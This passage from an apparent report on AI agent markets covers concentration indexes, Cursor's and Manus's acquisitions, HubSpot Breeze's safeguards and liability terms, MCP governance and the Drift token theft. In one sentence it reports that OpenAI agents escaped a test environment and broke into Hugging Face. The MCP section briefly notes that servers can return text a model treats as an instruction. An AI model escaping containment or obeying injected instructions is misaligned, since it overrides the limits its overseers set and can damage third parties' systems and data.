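Some of the labs' revenue goes to cloud companies. In 2025, Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). It paid them about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar. Computing costs far more. By the time of its amended filing, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with partners including Amazon and Google.

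Google therefore sells Gemini in competition with Claude, takes a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude, rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index treats Anthropic and Google as independent rivals. If Google's investment makes it less eager to undercut Anthropic, the score of 4,067 overstates how competitive the market is. On the other hand, Amazon and Google give Anthropic access to customers who might otherwise have bought only from Amazon or Google, and Anthropic's prospectus presents the arrangement as an advantage for that reason.

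### How the answer changes with the market chosen

A business that buys access to a model still needs software to coordinate its agents. This software, often called an orchestration platform, controls when each agent runs, what it may access and what happens if a step fails. In August 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat asked 162 organisations with at least 100 employees which platform was their main one. Of these, 53 named OpenAI's, 39 Google's and 18 Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

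Those answers correspond to shares of 32.7%, 24.1% and 11.1%, whose squares add up to 1,773. The other 52 organisations, almost a third of the total, would raise the index to 1,793 if each used a different platform, or to 2,118 if they were concentrated on as few platforms as possible without any overtaking Anthropic's. Agent platforms are therefore around the 1,800 threshold, with a score about half that of model access.

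The two sources also rank the companies differently. Anthropic has 55% of API spending in Menlo's data but is the main platform for only 11% of VentureBeat's respondents, while Google has 9% of the spending and is the main platform for 24% of respondents. A company can run Claude models on someone else's platform, which may explain part of the difference. The samples also differ, since Marshall's respondents volunteered and mostly came from mid-sized companies outside technology. The survey counts organisations rather than dollars, so a large bank has the same weight as a firm with 100 employees. Microsoft led earlier rounds of the survey in the spring and in July, and Anthropic led in June. Marshall attributes these changes to who answered and treats the August results as a snapshot.

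A third way of drawing the boundary produced one of the most quoted figures about the industry. In May 2026, the news site The Information calculated that Anthropic and OpenAI received 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups, which together were earning nearly $80 billion a year. Even an equal split of that 89% between the two labs would give the group an index of at least 3,960. But the group includes the two labs, which are far larger than anything usually called a startup, and leaves out public companies. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* mentions some of the missing revenue, including sales by Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow and at least $6 billion from Microsoft's Copilot products. Adding Microsoft's $6 billion alone would reduce the two labs' share to about 83%.

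| Market | Source of the shares | Shares used | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise model access, 2025 | Tully and colleagues | 40%, 27%, 21% | 2,770 |
| Enterprise model access, 2026 | Menlo Ventures | 55%, 31%, 9% | 4,067 |
| Coding tools, 2026 | Rojas | 70% for two products | At least 2,450 |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 | Marshall | 33%, 24%, 11% | 1,793 to 2,118 |
| Revenue of 34 AI startups, May 2026 | MediaPost | 89% for two companies | At least 3,960 |

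For competition policy, the right market boundary depends on what a customer could switch to. A bank unhappy with Claude's price can try GPT, but an HR application can't replace either, so it makes sense to treat model access as its own market. The boundary for agent platforms is less certain because many companies could write the coordinating software themselves. For safety, it may matter more who controls a particular decision. A few labs decide what most enterprise models will refuse to do, while a wider group of companies supplies the platforms on which businesses set their agents' permissions.

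### Open-weight models in spending and in usage

Spending figures understate how much businesses use models they can download. Menlo found that open-source models, roughly what other researchers call open-weight models, receive 4% of enterprise spending but account for 19% of usage. If both figures are accurate, businesses pay about 5.6 times as much per unit of usage for closed models as for open ones.

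The real difference in cost is probably smaller. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers pays for hardware and electricity but may pay nothing for the model. Menlo's 2025 figures excluded the cost of running models on services such as Fireworks, which rents out access to open-weight models. If the 2026 figures do the same, they leave out much of what users pay to run open-weight models.

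The market is also less concentrated when measured by usage. If the labs split the closed models' 81% of usage in the same proportions as spending, the index for model access would fall from 4,067 to about 2,900, plus a little for the open-weight developers. That is still high. The true figure could be quite different because the labs charge different prices, but open-weight models would need a much larger share of usage to bring the index under 1,800.

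These models' share rose from 11% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, but this only returned it to the level Tully and colleagues reported in 2024, before Meta's Llama, the most popular family, fell behind. The choice of models has changed since then. Chinese models made up only 1% of enterprise API usage in 2025, yet Airbnb was already relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-facing AI features. If Airbnb runs Qwen on its own machines, that work adds little or nothing to any supplier's share of spending, however many customers it serves.

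## Cursor and Manus, two agent startups bought by larger companies

Cursor, whose agent writes software, and Manus, whose agent does general office work such as research and data analysis, both grew quickly using other companies' models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025, but the Chinese government ordered the two companies to undo the deal, and Manus became independent again in September 2026. The sales changed who controlled each startup, but any effect on safety is much harder to find.

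### Cursor's suppliers were also its rivals

Anysphere, a San Francisco startup, launched Cursor in 2023. The company built the scaffolding and rented most of the models. Cursor's annualized revenue reached $3 billion by the end of April 2026, up from $2 billion in February, and more than 3,000 customers were each paying at least $100,000 a year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

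The rented models came mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Codex and Claude Code compete with Cursor. For a while Anthropic may have needed Cursor nearly as much as Cursor needed Claude. Amplifying, a site that profiles AI companies, repeats a report that Cursor once accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. Claude Code then made Anthropic less dependent on Cursor. The research firm Sacra estimates in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that Claude Code overtook Cursor in late 2025 and was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. That was more than Cursor's entire revenue at the time, only part of which went to Anthropic.

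### How a model provider can squeeze its own customer

Suppose a startup pays a provider $150 a month for the tokens that a heavy user consumes. The provider then launches its own agent and charges similar users $100 a month. The startup must either match that price and lose $50 a month on each heavy user, or lose those users to the provider. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The provider can do this without charging the startup more for tokens, because it can supply its own agent at cost, or below cost if it has enough money.

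Some evidence suggests that Cursor faced one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, which relies on Forbes reporting, cites an internal Cursor analysis that found a subscriber to Anthropic's $200-a-month plan could use up to $2,000 worth of computing a month. A person who had seen other analyses later put the figure at about $5,000. Both figures are upper limits, the first comes from a competitor, and the computing may have cost Anthropic much less than it would have charged an outside customer. Cursor also subsidised its own consumer subscriptions, though less heavily, and made money on its business plans.

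Cursor had already changed its pricing in June 2025, replacing a plan that cut users off after 500 requests with credits tied to the cost of outside models. The programmer Simon Willison recounted that some customers ran up large bills before they noticed, and that Cursor offered refunds. According to the software company Tessl, Anysphere blamed the rising cost of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Where's Your Ed At's *Anthropic Is Bleeding Out* argues that Anthropic forced the change by raising costs for its largest customer a few weeks after launching Claude 4. The timing fits that account, but some requests had also begun to use far more tokens than others, which would have made a flat price hard to sustain whichever company supplied the model. Cursor's costs clearly rose, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic was trying to weaken Cursor.

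A provider can also cut off access, as Anthropic did to Windsurf, another coding startup, in June 2025. After Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of the startup's direct capacity for its Claude 3.x models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and was willing to keep paying, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It found some capacity elsewhere, stopped offering Claude directly to free users and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users could still buy access from Anthropic themselves and connect it to Windsurf.

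Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, confirmed that the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of the startup's reported sale to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that nobody had confirmed the sale, so Anthropic was acting on reports about who might own its customer. OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought Windsurf instead.

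Withholding only the newest models is a milder version of the same thing. Anthropic gave Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot direct access to Claude 4 at its launch in May 2025 but left out Windsurf, according to Best of AI's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* (2025). Windsurf's paying users had to supply their own API keys for Claude Sonnet 4 until 16 July, eight weeks after the launch. The American Bazaar describes one customer, the startup founder Ronald Mannak, who switched to Cursor then because he could use Claude 4 more easily there, though one customer's switch is weak evidence of how large the effect was.

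Lastly, a provider could study how people use its customer's product and copy whatever proves popular. Anthropic and OpenAI were well placed to do this, since they received the text of each call, but neither dispute produced evidence that they did. In its statement, Windsurf complained about capacity and short notice but made no accusation about data. The best-documented misuse was by a provider's customer. Musk admitted in court in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation.

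### Cursor's own models and the sale to SpaceX

Cursor first tried to escape this dependence by making its own models. According to Amplifying, it began an internal effort in January 2026 to rely less on the frontier labs and control its own prices. Its Composer models are built on open-weight models from China's Moonshot AI. Cursor described Composer 2.5, released in May, as more than 85% its own work, although that figure depends heavily on how one measures the work.

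Building on an open-weight model protects a startup well against most kinds of pressure from the model's developer. Once Cursor had downloaded the parameters, Moonshot could not withdraw them, charge for each token or read users' prompts. Moonshot could stop publishing new versions, but Cursor would still have the old ones. The main drawback is the cost of computing, since Cursor had to find the chips to train and run its models.

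SpaceX absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. It had plenty of chips but few business customers for its models. In April it announced that it had the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies to work together (Associated Press, 2026). It chose to buy in June, days after going public, and paid in stock. The purchase took effect on 14 August, and Cursor announced that it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips (Bloomberg, 2026).

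The Decoder suggests that Cursor was more willing to sell because the companies whose models it rented were also competing with it. That is plausible, but the price was 20 times Cursor's annual revenue rate in April, which would have tempted founders without that problem too. Cursor and its buyer, which is also a rival of those suppliers, had been training a model together and released it in July as Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes it as a tool for coding and agentic work, available on every Cursor plan.

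### OpenAI's threat to leave

Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. The supply contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives 12 November as the cutoff date, the longest notice the contract allowed, and rules out providing any future models before then, including the forthcoming Astra. The company said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk's takeover and xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) links the complaint about xAI to the distillation that Musk had admitted.

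Cursor was much better protected than Windsurf had been. It had eleven weeks' notice, and its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. Developers could still have used their own API keys or reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Truell nonetheless objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

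Cursor had negotiated its notice period by contract, and a smaller startup might get far less. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) looks at whether European law would help. Since September 2025, EU rules have allowed cloud customers to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. But the rules don't protect a customer whose provider wants to end the service, and nobody has ruled on whether access to a model counts as a cloud service.

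OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models on the day of the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, two days after SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The product now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that the agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but the companies have not published them. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some of TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about the reversal, such as that OpenAI wants more revenue before a stock market listing.

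Anthropic treated the two coding startups differently. In 2025 it refused to supply Windsurf because OpenAI might buy the startup. In 2026 its co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, although Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, makes a competing model. Anthropic may have seen SpaceX as a weaker competitor than OpenAI. It also rents computing power from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month, and would have good reason to avoid a quarrel. Whatever the explanation, a startup can't assume that its provider will treat it the same way whichever rival owns it.

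### Manus's eight months under Meta

Manus also began by using other companies' models. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, launched the agent in March 2025. Ji, one of the company's leaders, said at the time that it ran on Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen (Fortune, 2025). The agent worked inside its own virtual computer. In one demonstration, it opened an archive of job applications, scored them against the user's criteria and wrote up a ranking. Annual revenue reached $100 million within eight months, according to *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026). Unlike Cursor, whose main trouble came from its suppliers, Manus had its main trouble with a government.

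Manus moved from China to Singapore, cut most of its Chinese staff and stopped serving customers in China. Small calls this strategy "Singapore-washing". A company in Singapore could hope to avoid both US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies and China's efforts to stop its AI founders from taking their businesses abroad.

Meta announced the purchase on 29 December 2025. It planned to keep selling Manus and to put Manus's agents into products such as the Meta AI assistant, according to Fortune (2025). It also promised to remove Manus's remaining Chinese owners and end any Manus operations in China. *China shuts down Manus acquisition* reports that Chinese authorities nevertheless opened a security review in January, citing technology exports, data transfers and cross-border acquisitions. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency,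 prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal.

Meta maintained that the purchase was legal but did not fight the order, according to *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026). From the start of June, Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. Meta told employees in an internal memo that it was "sunsetting" the service and that they should move existing projects to its own systems, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026).

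Former investors then bought the company back for $2 billion. The buyers included the Chinese internet company Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The American firm Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta bought Manus, did not take part. Tencent acquired Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. This account comes from one unnamed person close to Manus, and the stakes may have changed since August. The founders still run the company, which formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026).

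The sale price suggests that Meta had little bargaining power. Sacra estimates that Manus's annualized revenue rose from $127 million at the end of 2025 to $450 million in June 2026. If those estimates are right, Meta bought Manus for almost 16 times its annualized revenue and sold it for less than five times.

### What the new owners meant for users' data

The Manus reversal burdened users who had no part in the dispute. On 11 August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought the company. Those users had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back it up. They then lost access to their accounts for two days and could restore their work from 25 August.

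Manus provided the backup tools, stopped charging affected users during the backup period and promised repeated reminders. But people who had signed up with an Apple or Facebook account would see the reminders only in the app, and those who didn't open it for two weeks could have lost eight months of work. Manus attributed the deletion to legal requirements in "specific jurisdictions". It did not say how many people were affected or name the jurisdictions, so users would not have known which government to complain to.

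A business that deploys an agent should keep its own copy of anything important. An agent's account can hold finished work, instructions and records of what it did, and those records may be the only evidence of who approved a payment if a customer later asks. Neither the business nor the startup could have prevented the order that led to the deletion.

Nothing similar happened at Cursor, but its data also came under new control. According to Sacra, SpaceX wanted the deal partly for Cursor's large collection of developers' edits, which could help train coding models. A company that trusted an independent startup with its code now deals with a subsidiary of the company that trains Grok. What SpaceX may do with a customer's code depends on the customer's contract and settings. Even so, a model developer learns much more about how people use a startup's product by buying the startup than by selling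 it access to models.

### Who could give the orders

OpenAI's power over Cursor came from a contract, and it cited safety as one reason for using that power. It said it relies on custom contracts to make sure large partners follow its terms, and that the integration "provides for safety at scale". It also wrote of a new level of accountability for Astra. The safety concern had some basis, because Engadget reports that OpenAI had slowed Astra's development after its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

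A model provider can therefore act as a private regulator of the agent builders it supplies. It can set conditions that no law requires and enforce them within weeks. But outsiders can't see the conditions, so they can't tell whether the protections in the December agreement would stop people from misusing agents or mainly stop SpaceX from distilling OpenAI's models, which is at least as much a commercial concern as a safety one.

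As the owner, SpaceX can now decide which model Grok Build suggests first, what its agents may do by default and which safety tests to run. Truell has become SpaceX's senior vice president for AI software, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), so at least one person who made those decisions before the sale is still involved. He has promised to keep offering a choice of models.

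Manus had a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, headquarters in Singapore, data stored in Singapore and the United States, and an American owner, Meta. But the decisive order came from Beijing. China could act because Manus's founders and technology had come from there and because Meta chose not to resist. Rules based on place of incorporation, which the AI Agent Index uses for its country counts, would not account for this kind of power.

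The order also concerned ownership and technology transfer, and it made no public demand about how the agent should behave. In June, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. That would make it easier for Chinese regulators to make demands about the agent's behavior.

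### Safety staff or a lost competitor

People who favour such purchases can argue that a large company has more security engineers and lawyers than a startup, and that more regulators and journalists watch it. Cursor had only about 700 employees. Its new owner has to report major deals in public filings, and the sale needed regulatory approval, as The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* notes. The purchase may also have brought Cursor under laws written for frontier developers.

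But there is little sign that any of this made either agent safer. The announcements about Cursor dealt with chips, speed and choice of models, and those about Manus dealt mostly with accounts and data. Neither purchase is known to have led to a new published safety policy. SpaceX was short of staff itself. Its AI division had lost dozens of engineers and data trainers, and Musk had been moving people over from Starlink and Tesla to replace them. The purchase probably brought SpaceX more expertise in building agents than it brought Cursor in making them safe. Meta had only four months before the Chinese order, so we can conclude little from its case.

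The argument about competition is stronger in principle, though the usual measure of market concentration barely captures it. When companies with market shares of *a* and *b* percent merge, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. Cursor's April revenue was roughly 9% of the coding market, which Menlo puts at $34 billion. A buyer would have needed nearly 6% of that market for the increase to reach the regulators' threshold of 100 points. SpaceX's coding tools probably had a much smaller share, since Bloomberg says few businesses had adopted its AI products.

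The index also doesn't capture the change in Cursor's incentives. Cursor was a very large buyer of models and was independent of the labs, so it could move its users to whichever model was best or cheapest. Its owner now has a reason to steer them towards Grok. There is no evidence yet that it does, and Grok Build still offers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as some open-weight ones. The purchase may even have increased competition among the labs by giving a weaker one a popular product. SpaceXAI gained ground among Ramp's business customers in October, although some of that gain may be existing Cursor customers who are now counted as SpaceXAI's.

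Sacra's estimates suggest that Manus kept growing after Meta bought it. But Meta intended to build the agent into its own products, which might eventually have eliminated Manus as a separate competitor. The Chinese order prevented this, though it caused disruption for users. Manus still has ties to a large company. Caixin reported in August that Manus's biggest shareholder was one of the largest technology companies in China.

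## HubSpot and other software firms that build agents on rented models

HubSpot sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep records of their customers, such as purchases and complaints. Its Breeze agents work with those records to do tasks such as researching a company before a sales call or answering support questions. Like Cursor, HubSpot rents models from companies that also sell agents. But HubSpot already holds the data and permissions that a business agent needs, so its suppliers would find it harder to replace than Cursor. HubSpot's contracts leave most of the cost of an agent's mistakes with the businesses that deploy it.

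### From a template to an agent that runs by itself

A customer who wants an agent usually starts with one that HubSpot has already written. According to HubSpot's *Use assistants and agents in Breeze studio*, the customer can read the agent's default instructions but not change them. The default tools, which can include searching the web and reading or changing customer records, are also fixed. The customer can add instructions on tone or format, upload documents about the business, and choose what information the agent needs for each run. After a test run, the customer publishes the agent. According to HubSpot's *Build agents with Breeze Assistant*, customers using a newer builder can skip most of this setup by describing the agent in plain language, and an AI assistant then proposes the goal, tools and sources.

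Staufer and colleagues rate this design stage L1 to L3 because a person is still making or approving the choices. The level rises to L5 once the customer attaches a trigger, such as a new contact or a change to a record. If someone fills in a web form overnight, an agent can look up that person's employer, write a summary and pass it to the next step of an automated workflow before anyone at the business is awake. HubSpot limits automated agents to 1,000 runs a day in Breeze Studio and, according to its *Run agents using workflows*, to 500 a day when they are started from a workflow. An afternoon spent setting up an agent can therefore determine thousands of actions a week.

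Whether a person must approve those actions depends on the tool. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze required approval by default, though agents started by a trigger could work without it. Under HubSpot's instructions for outside developers, a tool that takes an action also needs a user's review unless the customer changes the setting. But the Breeze Studio guide includes steps for turning on review of changes to customer records, which implies that this review is off by default. A business should therefore check the setting for each tool.

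Two other safeguards have changed since the Index's cutoff date. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent. HubSpot now mentions a manual pause in its terms, and agents also pause when they reach a spending limit the customer has set. The researchers also considered Breeze relatively contained because it worked mainly on a company's own databases. The newer builder lets customers connect agents to outside systems, according to HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder*, so an agent's mistakes can spread further.

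### A model that the customer does not choose

HubSpot, which chooses Breeze's model for its customers, changed the default model for Breeze Studio agents from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 on 12 January 2026, according to Digital Applied's *HubSpot Breeze AI Agent Workflows* (2026). GPT-5 was the stronger model, but a business that had tested its agent in December was running it on a different model by mid-January.

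OpenAI may no longer be the only supplier. ConductAtlas' *AWS AI service provider for HubSpot AI* captured HubSpot's list of data processors in September 2026, when it included Amazon's cloud business, which resells models from several developers. Webs' *HubSpot AI and Customer Data* reports that the list also includes Anthropic. HubSpot also uses some of its own models. A listed supplier's models may run some of HubSpot's many other AI features rather than its Breeze agents.

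ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments, by contrast names the models it offers. Its *Third Party LLM Model Cards* lists eleven from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, which ServiceNow provides "as-is", without training or changing them. Customers therefore know which models they might be using and can look up the original developers' safety tests, but those tests don't cover the effects of ServiceNow's scaffolding.

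### What each party controls, sees and has promised

The table below follows a Breeze agent from the model provider to the person on the receiving end. It is based on HubSpot's published terms and guides. OpenAI's contract with HubSpot is private, so the first row relies on HubSpot's description of it.

| Party | Controls | Can see | Position under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider, such as OpenAI | How the model behaves and whether to keep supplying it | The inputs HubSpot sends and the outputs the model returns | Has agreed with HubSpot not to train on customer data; has no liability to the deployer if it counts as a HubSpot licensor |
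| HubSpot, the agent builder | The choice of model, the default instructions and tools, the approval defaults; can suspend an account | The records and agent settings on its platform, but not the inner workings of a rented model | Owes the deployer at most twelve months' fees for most failures, and nothing for most losses from beta products |
| Deployer, the business using the agent | The trigger, extra instructions, documents, staff access and whether approvals stay on | The agent's output and sources, but not how the model reached its answer | Is responsible for what goes into the agent and what comes out |
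| Affected third party, such as a shopper who writes to the business | Nothing in the system | Usually only the message that arrives | Has no rights under the contract |

HubSpot asks its model providers to keep no data "wherever possible", which protects privacy but leaves the providers with less evidence if something goes wrong. OpenAI's policies allow it to share samples of customer content with contractors who help review it, if its models flag that content as breaking its rules. A shopper's complaint could therefore, in principle, pass through a company that neither the shopper nor the deployer has heard of.

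The last row of the table, which covers the affected person, lists the least. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms generally leave it to the deployer to tell people they are dealing with an AI, so the shopper may not even know that an agent was involved.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

HubSpot's general terms, last changed on 14 April 2026, cap each side's liability to the other at the fees for the previous twelve months. They also rule out claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. Suppose a business that pays $20,000 a year has a Breeze agent answering its customers, and the agent wrongly promises 500 of them a $100 refund. Honouring those promises would cost the business $50,000. It could recover at most $20,000 from HubSpot, and probably much less. HubSpot's *Product Specific Terms* make the customer responsible for the text an agent generates and warn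 that it may be inaccurate.

HubSpot accepts no liability for beta services, not even the $20,000, except where the law forbids it to exclude liability. Its product page has labelled more than a dozen Breeze agents as public or private betas, including those for company research and customer health. According to the Breeze Studio guide, customers tick a box to join the beta when they install an agent.

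The cap has exceptions, and the largest one favours HubSpot. Customers must cover HubSpot's costs, without limit, if an outsider sues it over their illegal use of the software, their breach of the terms or their use of other companies' products. HubSpot makes a similar promise only for claims that its software infringes a patent, trademark or copyright. A person harmed by an agent can still sue HubSpot or the deployer under consumer, privacy or negligence law, since a contract between two companies can't waive someone else's rights. But the deployer could end up paying much of the cost whichever company the person sues.

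Caps of this kind are common in business software, and there are decent arguments for them. HubSpot can't know whether a customer will use an agent to summarise news articles or to settle disputes about money, and it would have to charge everyone more if it insured the riskiest uses. The deployer also chooses the trigger and can keep approvals on. But the terms tell customers to review all AI output independently before using or sharing it, which would take almost 17 hours a day at 500 runs and two minutes per review. A business would have little reason to use a trigger if it had to do all those reviews, but skipping them would weaken its case if it later complained.

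HubSpot can charge for a conversation with its customer service agent as resolved if the person does not reply within 72 hours. Some of these people will have received a good answer, but others will have given up. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 test tasks and complied with the business's policies 69% of the time. Those tasks may be harder than ordinary support questions, but the results are a good reason not to assume that people who stop replying got the help they needed.

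HubSpot also passes the risk of depending on model providers on to its customers. It promises 99.95% availability, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, but outages in its AI features caused by an outside provider do not count towards that limit. HubSpot may also cut back its AI features at any time, even during a subscription. It can therefore switch models when a supplier fails, and its customers have no contractual right to an agent that keeps working the same way.

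### Why owning the customer records matters

To draft a reply to an angry customer, an agent needs a record of what the customer bought, who has already spoken to them and whether the employee using the agent may see the account. HubSpot already has this information, while a frontier lab has to request it. For example, when a sales representative uses the connector between Anthropic's Claude and HubSpot to ask about upcoming deals, Claude shows only the deals that HubSpot already allows that person to view. Without HubSpot's permissions, Anthropic or the customer would have to recreate years of decisions about who may see which records.

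MK (2026), in *AI agents are changing SaaS*, reports a version of this argument from Vishal Singh, co-founder of the Indian startup Rayform AI. Singh expects agents to sit on top of products such as Salesforce and HubSpot, doing the work while those products keep the records. Products that only put a convenient screen on a narrow task would be in trouble, while those that own data, permissions and customer history could survive as infrastructure. This fits the large shares that established firms hold in markets such as IT and human resources software. Infrastructure may be a less comfortable business, though, because HubSpot will find it harder to sell anything else to employees who stop opening it and let an outside agent use it for them.

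A company that holds the records can respond by controlling how outsiders reach them. On 29 May 2025, Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace chat service, to bar outside software firms from exporting messages in bulk or keeping long-term copies, even when the customer whose employees wrote the messages had agreed. The Information reported that June that the change affected Glean, among others. Glean builds a searchable index of a business's documents and messages for its agents to use. It could still search messages through Slack, but it could no longer keep its own index of them.

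Slack also slowed down commercial apps that it had not approved for its marketplace. They could now request a channel's history only once a minute and receive 15 messages each time, so reading a million messages would take more than six weeks. The old limits allowed about 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, so the same job could take 20 minutes. Tools that a customer built for its own use kept the faster rate.

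Salesforce presented the change as a way to protect customers' data, and large copies of private messages at outside companies are a security risk. But Salesforce also sells agents and search tools that compete with Glean's, and it set no comparable limit on itself. It may well have wanted both to protect data and to hold back competitors. Either way, a customer's permission was no longer enough to let an outside company keep such copies.

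HubSpot has been more welcoming to outside agents, but it keeps similar powers. *Our Ecosystem Vision for the Agent Era & Updated Developer Terms* (2026), which took effect on 4 May, confirms that customers own their data and that HubSpot's rules for developers also cover agents. Outside developers may no longer use data from HubSpot's connections to train AI models, except for some work on behalf of a single customer. HubSpot exempts technology partners "in good standing" from this ban, and it can cut off any developer whose use harms HubSpot or its customers. HubSpot may train its own models on customers' data unless they opt out. A startup with a better idea for a sales agent would therefore have less data to learn from than HubSpot, at least until it became a partner.

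A company can account for a tiny share of spending on models and still decide which agents may work with its customers' records, so a concentration index based on that spending misses this power. The power can help governance as well as harm it. HubSpot and Salesforce can require every outside agent to respect an employee's permissions, and can shut out one that misbehaves, faster than any regulator could.

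### The Model Context Protocol and who runs it

Outside agents now usually reach such records through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that most agents in the Index support. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each pair of agent and tool, so ten agents and fifty tools could need 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each agent and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for 60 implementations in total.

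The tool's owner or someone else sets up a small program called an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends it a list of available actions, describing each one and the information it requires. A CRM server might offer "find a contact" and "add a note". The model reads the list and picks an action, the agent's software sends the request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. The model then decides what to do next.

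Two engineers at Anthropic, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created the protocol, and the company released it in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced support for it the following spring. In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux operating system and many other shared software projects. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with backing from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Bloomberg.

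The transfer divided control between two groups. A board drawn largely from the companies that pay for membership sets the budget and chooses which new projects to accept. The protocol's maintainers, the engineers who review proposed changes in public, still decide what goes into the standard. Anthropic's engineers led that group at the time of the transfer, so the company kept a lot of practical influence. But it gave up the ability to change the licence or withdraw the protocol on its own, which a competitor would have had most reason to fear. The businesses that deploy agents can comment on proposals, but neither they nor the people whose records pass through the connections have a guaranteed seat.

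An open protocol also doesn't give everyone access to a company's data, because the owner of a server still decides who may connect, what they can do and what it costs. HubSpot's agent builder accepts only the MCP servers that HubSpot supports, and Staufer and colleagues note that companies often promote their own connectors over open ones. The standard doesn't make a connection safe either. A server can return text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, and an agent with permission to change records can change the wrong ones. MCP includes rules for how an agent proves it has been given access, but the people who set up the connection decide how much access to give and for how long.

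### The theft of Salesforce data through Drift

A theft in August 2025 showed the risk of giving an agent broad access that never expires. Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, was an AI chat agent that talked to visitors on business websites and recorded promising ones in the business's Salesforce account. It held tokens that let it into these accounts without a password. Thieves obtained the tokens from Salesloft and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. An MCP connection with the same broad access would carry a similar risk, although Drift connected to Salesforce through an ordinary link rather than MCP.

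In the table's terms, Salesloft was the agent builder, and the thieves breached its systems first. The deployers were businesses such as Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products. They lost data even though the thieves had not broken into their own networks. The affected third parties were those companies' customers. The stolen records included their contact details and support requests, some of which contained passwords or keys. The model provider was not involved, and even a perfect safety test of the model would not have prevented the theft, because the thieves used Drift's keys without needing the agent to do anything.

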